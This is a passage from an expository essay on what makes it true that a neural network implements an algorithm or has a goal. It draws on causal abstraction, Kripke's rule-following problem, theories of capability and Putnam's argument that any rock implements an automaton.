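# What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm or have a goal

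## Functions, algorithms and trained networks

An artificial neural network is a system that learns a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. People who study a trained network often describe it in terms from programming or psychology, saying that it carries out a certain algorithm or has a certain goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about what would make such a description correct, at first for brains and ordinary computers. Neural networks are an unusually good test case because researchers can read and change any number inside them.

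### Networks and training

A network consists of units in layers. While the network processes an input, each unit has a number called its activation. The activations of the first layer encode the input and those of the last layer encode the output. Each connection from one unit to a unit in the next layer has a weight, a number that stays fixed while the network runs. To get a unit's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. With ReLU, a unit with incoming activations x₁, …, xₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ has the activation max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ).

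Training sets a network's weights by gradually adjusting them to optimise a loss function, a measure of how well the network does on its task (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A training program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, which for an arithmetic task might be the squared difference between the output and the right answer. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for up to billions of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the loss is large when the network gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

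In this plain form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on the examples get the same loss, however much their middle-layer activations differ. A low loss therefore does not determine how the network arrives at its answers.

### One function, many algorithms

An input-output function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever process produces it. An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing such a function, and many algorithms can compute the same one. To add 1, 3 and 5, one can start from the left, getting 4 and then 9, or from the right, getting 8 and then 9. Both procedures give the same total for any three numbers, but their intermediate sums can differ.

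*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) uses a table that pairs the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the outputs 4, 6, 8 and 10. A network that reproduces the table might double its input and then add two, add one and then double, or have memorised the four answers. Testing it on 5 would reveal memorisation, because it would have no stored answer for that input. The other two methods give the same output for every number, so no further input can distinguish between them.

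The philosopher Ned Block makes the same point about multiplication in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. He describes a program that multiplies m by n by adding m to zero n times, counting n down by one at each pass until it reaches zero. He then compares two multipliers that both take and return decimal numbers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies, and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block holds that these devices are not computationally equivalent, even though they have the same input-output function.

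It is harder to settle when two programs implement the same algorithm. Requiring only that they compute the same function is too coarse. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of finding the shortest set of links that joins a collection of points, where an exhaustive search returns the same answers as an efficient method but takes far more computation. An earlier paper with the same title, by Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), argues that no precise criterion captures the ordinary notion of "the same algorithm". One of its examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Starting from 17 and 5, a version that uses division gets the remainder 2 in one step, while a version that uses subtraction takes three (12, 7, 2). It is debatable whether these are two algorithms or one, because on a simple machine that writes numbers as rows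 of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions do the same thing. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* sorts programs into groups that count as one algorithm, but concedes that the sorting is ultimately a subjective decision.

Block's account helps to explain why. Analysis of a computation into steps stops at operations he calls primitive, for which only the input-output function matters. His example is an AND gate, a device that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. It can be made from switches and an electromagnet, or from a cat that pulls on its leash hard enough to open a gate only when it sees two mice. The two devices are computationally equivalent. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps and intermediate results belong to the algorithm.

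### The equality task

One small task has been a standard case for such claims. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. Two triangles followed by two squares get yes, because both pairs match. A triangle and a square followed by another triangle and square also get yes, because the objects in each pair differ. Two triangles followed by a triangle and a square get no. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test abstract thought in infants and animals (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons and most other species tested have not.

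An obvious algorithm has three steps: decide whether the first pair is the same, decide whether the second pair is the same, and check whether those two results agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a network of thirteen units around it. Let the objects be 0s and 1s, with x₁ and x₂ as the first pair and x₃ and x₄ as the second. In the first hidden layer, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the first pair is the same, and one of them is 1 if it is not. Two more units do this for the second pair. Write a for the difference within the first pair, |x₁ − x₂|, and b for the difference within the second, |x₃ − x₄|. The remaining layers work out

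max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

If the pairs are alike, a equals b and the output is 0. If one pair is the same and the other different, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and any output above zero means no.

Here the builders chose the weights to implement the algorithm, so its steps are easy to find in the network. A trained network's weights are not chosen this way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) report in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights of a network trained on the equality task provide no insight into whether it implements the three-step algorithm. They point out that, in one sense, everything about such a network is already known, since each activation follows from the weights by arithmetic. But the arithmetic does not describe the network in terms of pairs and sameness.

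### Same answers, different insides

With three shapes to choose from, the equality task has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. A table listing the answer to each input does the task perfectly without comparing any shapes. The natural way to rule out such a table is to test with new shapes. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on one set of objects and tested them on entirely different objects. Networks that had learned only to tell same from different within a single pair could do the two-pair task without further training. The result depended on how the input encoded the objects. The networks succeeded when each object was a pattern of numbers spread over many shared units, but failed when each object had its own input unit, because the weights from an unseen object's unit had not been trained.

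Tests on new objects give strong evidence against a table of the training examples, but they cannot rule out every table, because a large enough table exists for any finite range of inputs. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses this fact to argue against the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though vast. Block imagines a team of programmers who write out every one in which the second party's remarks make sense, speaking in the character of his Aunt Bertha. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth. Block writes that this machine "has the intelligence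 of a toaster", even though it would match Aunt Bertha on every possible input for an hour if the programmers had recorded exactly what she would have said each time.

Block grants that the machine is far too large to exist, but replies that a definition of intelligence must also hold for conceivable cases. He answers the charge that he is merely changing the meaning of "intelligent" with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's play is brilliant, but nobody who knew his method would credit him with it. Critics have attacked a different part of the argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism* maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that the nature of its inner processes is irrelevant. The narrower lesson about algorithms holds whichever side is right about intelligence, because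 both accept that the machine only looks up replies.

Language models are not pure lookup tables of this sort. Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the models memorise some training text word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text absent from the training data. Many other processes could still produce the same answers as a lookup table.

### Reaching inside

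If behaviour cannot decide between two algorithms, an experimenter can intervene on the system, which means setting one part of it to a chosen value and letting the rest run on from there. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers without error. It outputs 9 for the list 1, 3, 5 and 15 for the list 4, 5, 6. Suppose that the network adds from the left, and that one unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, which is 4 for the first list and 9 for the second. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 3, 5 again, but replaces that unit's activation with the one it had on 4, 5, 6. The output should now be 9 + 5 = 14. In a network that adds from the right, the intermediate sum for 4, 5, 6 is 11, so the corresponding swap should give 1 + 11 = 12. Without the swap, both networks give the same correct sums, so ordinary tests on these lists cannot distinguish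 them.

The hand-built equality network responds in the same way. Given 0, 0, 1, 1, it outputs 0, meaning that the pairs are alike. Copying the activations of the two units that compare the second pair from a run on 0, 0, 1, 0 into this run raises the output to 0.01, meaning that the pairs are not alike. Changing the second result of the three-step algorithm from "same" to "different" gives the same answer. The 81-row table has no such intermediate result to change.

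These swaps are called interchange interventions, and the theory of causal abstraction uses them to define implementation. The Stanford post reports that models with perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs can still fall short under interchange interventions. It is hard to know where to intervene, because an intermediate result may sit in one unit or be spread over many, and a large network has an astronomical number of candidate locations.

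Morrison doubts that most networks have parts that match an algorithm's steps, noting in 2024 that researchers had found such parts in only a handful of cases. He proposes identifying a network's algorithm by how quickly the network learns new functions. Going from 2x + 2 to 4x + 2 takes one change to a procedure that doubles and then adds two, but two changes to a procedure that adds one and then doubles. Going to 4x + 4 takes two changes to the first procedure and one to the second. Morrison trained two small networks on 2x + 2 from different starting weights, then retrained each on six related functions. One learned 4x + 4 and similar functions faster, while the other learned 4x + 2 and similar functions faster. He concludes that the first network does not implement the procedure that doubles first, but might implement the one that adds first. The proposal can therefore distinguish algorithms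 that give the same output for every input. Morrison acknowledges that it also makes the algorithm a network implements depend on its learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights, and so with identical activations on every input, could then count as implementing different algorithms because different training programs would be used to alter them.

### Training objectives and goals

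Claims about goals are complicated by the fact that training already has something called an objective. The training objective is the quantity, such as the loss, that the training program is meant to improve. The program computes it outside the network, and the network can run for years after training without anyone computing it again. A goal of the system's own, if it has one, is an outcome that its behaviour serves to bring about. The training objective helped to cause the network's weights, but it does not follow that the network pursues that objective. Training may have lowered the equality network's squared error on every example, but the trained network only compares shapes and then stops.

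Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that language models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because their initial training minimised errors in predicting tokens. The inference fails partly because later stages of training adjust the model towards other ends, such as giving responses that people ranked as helpful or honest. It also fails because the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner discuss abilities, but the same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose that training rewards a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and that every exit in training has a green door. The trained program may head for exits or for green doors, and the record of rewards is the same in both cases.

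Philosophers also disagree about how much a system needs before we can attribute goals to it. In Millière and Buckner's summary, Patrick Butlin holds that an agent is a system that can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. On his view, having desires requires more, including using goals in practical reasoning. Leonard Dung treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In Millière and Buckner's summary of his view, language models show some goal-directedness in pursuing accurate text prediction or reward. Training improves these same quantities, so attributing these goals to a model requires evidence from the trained model itself, beyond the fact that training used them.

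Claims that a trained network implements a particular algorithm or has a particular goal cover more than the cases anyone has observed, and people rely on them to predict what the network will do with new inputs. What about the network makes each kind of claim true?

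## Following a rule versus agreeing with it so far

Any finite record of answers agrees with many different rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke used this fact to question whether anyone ever follows one rule rather than another. He asked what could make it true that someone was following the intended rule and not a deviant one, which agrees with the intended rule in every case so far but differs from it in others. His main example is a person who uses the plus sign, and he later applied the same reasoning to computers. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, but presented it only as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

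### Addition and quaddition

Suppose that Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some number will always serve for the example.) A friend asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. According to the sceptic, Jones has always used "+" for a function called quaddition, or "quus" for short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives this definition:

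x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All of Jones's past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but questions whether Jones's "+" stands for addition.

Kripke concedes that the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, he argues, something must make it false. His argument has six steps:

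1. Jones's past answers agree with both addition and quaddition.
2. If Jones meant addition by "+", some fact about her made this so.
3. Such a fact would have to select addition from all the functions that fit her past answers, and it would have to show why she is justified in answering 125.
4. No fact about her behaviour, her mind or anything else meets both conditions.
5. So there was no fact about which function Jones meant.
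6. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word and speaker.

The sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and complete access to the facts about her past behaviour and her mind. If she still cannot find a fact that makes her someone who adds, Kripke concludes that no such fact exists. The challenge starts with what she meant in the past because a sceptic who doubted what words mean now could not state it.

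Jones might object that she learned addition from an instruction rather than from a list of sums. The instruction was to add the digits in each column and carry when the total exceeds nine. Kripke replies that the sceptic can question the instruction in the same way. Jones has applied the word "carry" only finitely many times, so it too could have a meaning that departs from the normal one in longer sums. A second instruction, explaining how to apply the first, would raise the same problem.

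Step 3 contains two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls extensionality and normativity. To satisfy the extensionality condition, a fact must fix the right answer in every case, including cases Jones has never met. Most philosophers accept this condition, but the normativity condition is more controversial. Kripke held that if Jones means addition, 125 is the answer she ought to give, not just the answer she will give. Some philosophers think this "ought" applies whatever she wants, while others think it applies only if she wants to speak the truth.

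The argument also applies to beliefs, intentions and desires, because the world may or may not match them. If someone wants to smoke a particular brand of cigar, only that brand satisfies the desire. The desire has to determine which cigars would satisfy it, including ones the person has never come across. But the person's past choices are compatible with deviant goals, just as past sums are compatible with quaddition.

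### What Jones would have answered

The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Jones had never come across 68 + 57, but she was already disposed to answer 125. According to a simple dispositional theory, she meant addition because she was disposed to answer such questions with the sum.

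One of Kripke's objections is now known as the finitude problem. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers this long. Jones's dispositions then fit both functions, just as her past answers did.

Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass would break if something struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could carry it there. Jones's dispositions, Blackburn argued, likewise extend to the answers she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses. Paul Boghossian rejected the comparison in 2015. The glass could have the same physical structure on Alpha Centauri as it has here, but Jones might need a brain the size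 of the universe to add the very long numbers. What she would do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now. Such a brain would also let her beat the world's best chess player, but nobody would say she has that potential now.

Jared Warren's 2020 version of the theory avoids the giant brain. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo 2021) explains it with the sum 1,091 + 2,906. Jones may not know the answer immediately, but she can reach 3,997 by working through the columns. With much longer numbers she would die before the last column, but she is still disposed to add the digits and the carry correctly in each column taken separately. Warren calls these linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum. Guardo finds this a promising answer to the finitude problem, since the actual Jones could take each step. The sceptic may still ask why these steps,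 in this order, make up one disposition, because Jones has many other dispositions that would yield a different function if linked with them.

The error problem is that even a person with dispositions for every case could be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what he means by "+", then he means a function that leaves out the carrying, and 28 is correct.

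Warren responds by counting only some dispositions. The answers that count are those a person gives in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and keeps giving on rechecking. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with the person's thinking. This definition does not mention meaning, so it avoids assuming what the theory is supposed to explain. It excludes the mistakes a person makes when drunk. But if Smith fails to carry when sober, and fails again on every recheck, the theory still implies that Smith means the function without carrying.

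The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection. Suppose Jones gives the sum in every normal situation. She could mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean a deviant function and be answering incorrectly. To exclude every deviant function, Warren seems to need to add the condition that Jones means addition, which would make his account circular. Warren can reply that, in his theory, the answers Jones gives in normal situations define what she means, so she cannot mean anything else.

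Guardo's main objection applies even if that reply works. Jones has dispositions to answer when drunk as well as when sober, and both are real facts about her. Guardo asks why only the sober ones should determine which answers are correct. He compares the theory with the view in neuroscience that people store general knowledge in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Neuroscientists can support that view with evidence from brain injuries and scans, and can sketch how the stored knowledge leads to remembering. Guardo argues that dispositionalists have no comparable explanation of how sober answers set a standard for all the others. In his view, Warren has shown at most that if sober answers do set the standard, words have the meanings we expect.

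### Simplicity, naturalness and irreducible meaning

Addition seems a simpler hypothesis than quaddition, which includes an arbitrary change at 57. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, so Jones might argue on the same grounds that she means addition. Kripke objects that Jones knows what she means without having to infer it as the best explanation of her past answers. According to Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, Kripke also worries that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any measure people adopted would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about it.

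In 1983, David Lewis offered a version that does not depend on human standards. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another. Green is more natural than "grue", which describes anything that is green before a certain date and blue after it. On his view, when a person's use of a word fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. He admitted that adding, unlike electric charge, is not perfectly natural. But quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, so it is less natural than adding and less eligible to be what Jones intends.

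If Lewis is right, facts about Jones and facts about the world together select addition, although neither could do so alone. Burgess compares this to cutting a diamond, where a jeweller's light tap can split the whole stone because the plane along which it splits is already there. Burgess nevertheless finds the idea incredible. Boghossian sees no sense of "natural" that would apply both to properties in laws of nature and to mathematical functions. Kripke's point about knowledge also applies, since Jones does not consult the structure of the universe to find out what she means. More recently, James Shaw has kept the preference for addition without Lewis's metaphysics, arguing that addition is the most regular continuation of Jones's clearly good answers, in the everyday sense of "regular".

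Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for an underlying fact. On their view, meaning addition is a state of its own kind, which nobody can explain in terms that do not already involve meaning. Kripke called this reply desperate and found it mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers. Boghossian, who sympathises with the view in the case of thoughts, replies that Kripke has not shown that anything is wrong with such states. He also concludes from the finitude problem that if there are definite facts about meaning, the non-semantic facts, including those about behaviour and dispositions, do not determine them. On that view, even complete knowledge of Jones's brain would leave open whether she meant addition.

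Kripke found the sceptic's conclusion intolerable, because it would mean that nobody ever means anything. He attributed to Wittgenstein a "sceptical solution", which accepts that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, but keeps the practice of saying that she does. Others may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy sums, and her mistakes are not bizarre. The practice is useful because it helps people decide whom to trust, for instance when they buy five apples from a grocer.

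A community probably cannot do what Jones could not, since it has also met only finitely many sums and its members may share a mistake. Wright (1984) holds that a community is ultimately no better placed than a lone speaker to give words an objective meaning. Boghossian also objects that the sceptical solution gives sentences about meaning a use other than stating facts, but still requires rules for when to use them. If there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about which rules govern these sentences either.

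### Kripke on machines

Jones could also argue that her brain may follow a definite rule because of the way it is built, as an adding machine seems to. Kripke discussed this in a long footnote in the 1982 book and developed his answer in lectures in 1984, which Burgess describes from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program, which different kinds of hardware could share.

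Kripke first considered finite automata, idealised machines with a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if it reads them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to store the carry. It cannot multiply numbers of any length, because the amount it would have to store has no upper limit. A functionalist who wants to say that people multiply must therefore compare them to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that never runs out of memory. But a Turing machine is an abstract program, and every physical machine that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down.

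Burgess illustrates the consequence with "nultiplication". This function gives the product of two numbers when both are below some number N, which is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, and zero otherwise. No machine will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ, so a machine's record of inputs and outputs cannot show which one it computes. The natural reply is that the machine would give the product of larger numbers too if it did not break down.

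Kripke's central objection is that this reply assumes the answer. A machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and the physical facts don't determine what it is supposed to do. We can describe in physical terms what would count as a malfunction if the machine were running program T, or if it were running program U, but neither description determines which program it is running. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) presents the argument as a circle. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we can't identify the breakdowns unless we already know the function. The same behavior could be a breakdown in a machine that adds and normal operation in a machine that computes something else.

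People rarely notice the circle with ordinary computers because they know what the designers intended. Kripke contrasts this with a machine that has fallen from the sky. Humans did not design the brain, and Burgess does not think that natural selection gives it a purpose, although some theorists of mechanisms do. Kripke's argument is related to one by Hilary Putnam, who founded this form of functionalism and later argued that any computational description can fit any physical system. Kripke needs only the weaker claim that a machine's physical behaviour doesn't single out one of the functions that fit it.

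Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the usual definition of physical computation would let it escape this circle and would also save functionalism. Such a reply must define normal operation without mentioning the function. An engineer can do part of this for an electronic adder by giving a range of temperatures and voltages and requiring that the wires stay intact. The adder then computes whatever function its circuits would produce under those conditions. The engineer can state these conditions without knowing whether the device adds, so they give a way out of Buechner's circle.

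Buechner can object that the choice of conditions is not neutral. If a device adds when it is cool and does something else when it is hot, calling the hot behaviour overheating already treats the cool behaviour as normal. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to computers generally. He distinguishes weak scepticism, which leaves some source of evidence that could justify a claim, from strong scepticism, which leaves none, and argues that Kripke's argument is more than the weak kind. He also considers the suggestion that a computer's users decide which function it computes, but notes that it is hard to say which users have that authority and how competent they must be.

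Stabler's reply looks strongest when the physical conditions are easy to specify and the device behaves the same way under all of them. It does not help when a device gives the "wrong" answer even though all its parts work as expected from the laws of physics and its wiring.

### A network that adds up to twenty digits

A trained network can be a device of this sort. Imagine one that takes two whole numbers of up to 30 digits each and gives the right sum whenever both have at most 20. With longer numbers, it makes Smith's mistake and drops every carry from the twenty-first column onwards, counting from the right. Given 6 × 10²⁰ and 7 × 10²⁰, which have 21 digits each, it outputs 3 × 10²⁰ instead of 13 × 10²⁰.

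There are at least three ways to describe this network:

- It computes addition and makes errors with long numbers.
- It computes bounded addition, which is defined only for numbers of up to 20 digits, so its outputs for longer numbers are neither right nor wrong.
- It computes exactly the function that it outputs, with carrying in some columns and not in others, and never makes an error.

The finitude problem hardly arises here. There are 10⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test, but the network's weights settle the output for each pair, and anyone who has the weights can work it out. Someone who has tested the network only on numbers of up to 15 digits can therefore still find out what it does with 25-digit numbers. Kripke had to imagine that Jones had access to all the facts about herself, and researchers who can read a network's weights come close to having such access to the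 network. For numbers of more than 30 digits, the network has no output at all, so its outputs cannot show whether it computes addition or a function that departs from addition at that length. A claim about what the network computes can avoid this gap by stating the range of inputs it covers. The gap matters again if someone changes the network to accept longer numbers.

The same holds for a language model with a fixed maximum input length. Its weights determine a score for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, which may involve chance, then picks one.

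The error problem remains. All three descriptions give the same 10⁶⁰ outputs, so no amount of testing can decide between them. They differ in which outputs they count as mistakes, and nothing in the weights marks any output as a mistake. Warren's conditions do not help to show that the network means or computes addition. It gives the same output each time it receives the same long numbers, and nothing interferes with it. Whether it passes a test based on majorities depends on how one counts the cases. Over its full range, it gives the wrong sum for more than 99 in 100 pairs, because most pairs of 30-digit numbers need a carry in one of the later columns. But if its users mostly enter short numbers, it gives the right sum in the overwhelming majority of cases that arise.

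Stabler's reply separates errors caused by faulty hardware from wrong sums produced by working hardware. If a faulty memory chip changes one of the network's weights, the output is an error because it differs from what the program and weights the engineers intended to run would produce on working hardware. But the network outputs 3 × 10²⁰ even when the hardware works, so a standard of normal operation that mentions only the hardware supports the third description, on which the network never errs. Buechner would add that the first description counts the dropped carries as a breakdown only because whoever gives it has already chosen addition as the function.

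The developers' intentions can supply a different standard. They trained the network to add, so it has failed at what they wanted. This is a good reason to call the network faulty, but it is little evidence of how the network works. If training had gone so badly that the network output zero for every input, it would also be a faulty adder by this standard. In ordinary software, the programmer writes the steps as well as choosing the purpose, but nobody chose the steps that a trained network carries out.

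Lewis's principle could favour addition, since it is more natural than a function that drops carries from the twenty-first column onwards. But in Jones's case, addition and quaddition both fitted her answers, and naturalness decided between them. Here only the less natural function fits every output, so someone who still prefers addition has to say how many wrong outputs its greater naturalness can outweigh.

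Part of the disagreement can be tested if each description includes a claim about the network's internal process. The network might use one process to add every column but fail to pass on the carry after the twentieth column. It might instead use separate processes for short and long numbers. Interventions could distinguish these cases even if the outputs were identical. In the first case, inserting the missing carry in the right place should produce the correct sum. Engineers could use that result to repair the network, and it would give some support to the description "faulty addition", although calling the network faulty would still assume that addition is the standard.

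### Competence, performance and capability

Cognitive scientists often explain mistakes using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is what a person does on a given occasion. A person who can recognise a genuine Ming vase may misjudge one in poor light without losing the ability. The distinction raises Kripke's problem again, because someone has to decide which failures count as interference and which show that the ability is missing.

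The philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to machine-learning models in their analysis of what it means for a model to have a capability. They first ask evaluators to specify what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, each test question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum. Evaluators also have to choose background conditions, such as the wording of the question and the procedure for picking tokens, and a poor choice can hide a capability. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture define, and count these other choices as part of the conditions in which it operates.

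On a simple analysis, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds in some set of background conditions. The word "reliably" excludes a program that picks tokens at random and happens to be right once. But Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success can also be a coincidence. A person might pass a test of spotting forged vases by remembering the labels from an earlier visit, or by picking out the damaged vases if those happened to be the forgeries. They cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's answers largely matched simple rules of thumb, such as accepting a conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. Its performance fell when the researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer.

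Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They say a model is able to do something if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing. They call being directed at a task "trying", but they do not assume that models have wills. In their test for trying, the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but the model will still say 57 if the user replaces 23 with 24, so it was not trying to add. An evaluator discards such cases and looks at how often the model succeeds in the rest.

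The condition also helps explain what happens when a model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that such training usually makes a model try less often to produce hate speech, for instance, but doesn't remove the ability, since some prompts can still get the model to produce it. They acknowledge a difficulty if the training were perfect and no prompt could make the model try. The model would then seem to have lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest that a revised analysis could require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model.

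The analysis lets evaluators investigate part of the dispute about the network that drops carries. Suppose the network belongs to a language model that can also write out its working. If it reliably adds 25-digit numbers when a user asks it to write down each column and carry, it has the ability, and its failures without written working were failures of performance. If it fails under all conditions, it lacks the ability to add numbers of that length, though it can add numbers of up to 20 digits. The evaluators don't need to decide in advance which conditions are normal, because success under one set of suitable conditions is enough to show the ability.

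Harding and Sharadin's analysis requires deciding in advance what counts as success, so it does not answer Kripke's sceptic. If all the test numbers are short, the same answers count as success at addition and at quaddition with a high enough threshold. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test cannot distinguish capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions.

The problem of error also arises in deciding what the network was trying to do. Its output for two 21-digit numbers changes when a digit changes and stays the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+", so by the proposed test it was trying to add and failed. But Harding and Sharadin also say that one task explains an output better than another if it better predicts the outputs for changed inputs. The function that drops carries predicts every output for long numbers, including the ones addition gets wrong.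 By that standard the network was not trying to add when it dropped a carry, so an evaluator would discard those outputs. The only long sums left would be those that needed no late carries, and the network would get all of them right, so it would seem able to add 30-digit numbers. To prevent this result, Harding and Sharadin warn evaluators not to credit a model with an ability if it tries on only a narrow range of questions, but this does not settle whether the network was trying to add the other long numbers.

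When behaviour is not enough, they suggest looking inside the model and intervening on its internal states. One network might compute the carry from the twenty-first column and then lose it, while another never computes it. Both would output 3 × 10²⁰, but we would have more reason to say that the first was trying to add.

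## Implementation as a mapping of states, and why it seems trivial

To find out whether the network that drops carries ever computes the missing carry, a researcher has to say which activations would count as that carry. Any claim that a system implements an algorithm requires a similar pairing between states of the system and states or steps of the algorithm. Around 1990, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such pairings are so easy to find that, on the usual definition of implementation, even a rock or a wall implements almost any program.

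### Pairing physical states with abstract ones

Philosophers mostly discuss the question using finite automata. An automaton consists of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state, and the output if there is one, for each state and input. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. Its state is the amount of money it holds towards the next sale:

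| State | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 5 cents, no output | 10 cents, no output |
| 5 cents | 10 cents, no output | 0 cents, Coke |
| 10 cents | 0 cents, Coke | 0 cents, Coke and 5 cents change |

According to the simple mapping account, a physical system implements an automaton if its physical states can be paired with the automaton's states so that the transitions match. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) makes this more exact by grouping the system's detailed physical states into types and using a mapping f to pair each type with a state of the automaton. If f pairs p₁ with m₁, and the automaton's rule leads from m₁ to m₂, then whenever the system is in p₁, it must go next into a type p₂ that f pairs with m₂. Any inputs and outputs of the automaton must also match.

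The grouping is necessary because a machine is almost never in exactly the same physical state twice. If a Coke machine holds 5 cents in the morning and again in the evening, its temperature and the positions of its atoms, at least, will have changed. Both physical states belong to the type that f pairs with "5 cents".

The account fits the common view that a device made of brass cogs can run the same program as one made of silicon. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, sees another advantage in the fact that whether a mapping exists does not depend on what anyone believes or finds useful. Cognitive scientists who want to explain minds as computations need such a definition, because one that mentioned beliefs or interests would presuppose what they are trying to explain.

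### A rock that runs ABAB

Putnam published his argument in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states and so runs A, B, A, B. Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements it over any period one likes. For a rock between 12:00 and 12:04, the construction goes as follows:

1. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings constantly change the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
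2. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and let s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the sets for the next three minutes. The sets do not overlap, because no total state recurs.
3. Pair A with "s₁ or s₃", and B with "s₂ or s₄".
4. The rock passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ in turn. Under this pairing, it therefore passes through A, B, A and B.

The rock implements the automaton according to the simple mapping account. If an automaton goes through the states A, B, C, A, for example, we can pair A with "s₁ or s₄", B with s₂ and C with s₃. This works for any automaton without inputs, as long as we divide the time into enough intervals.

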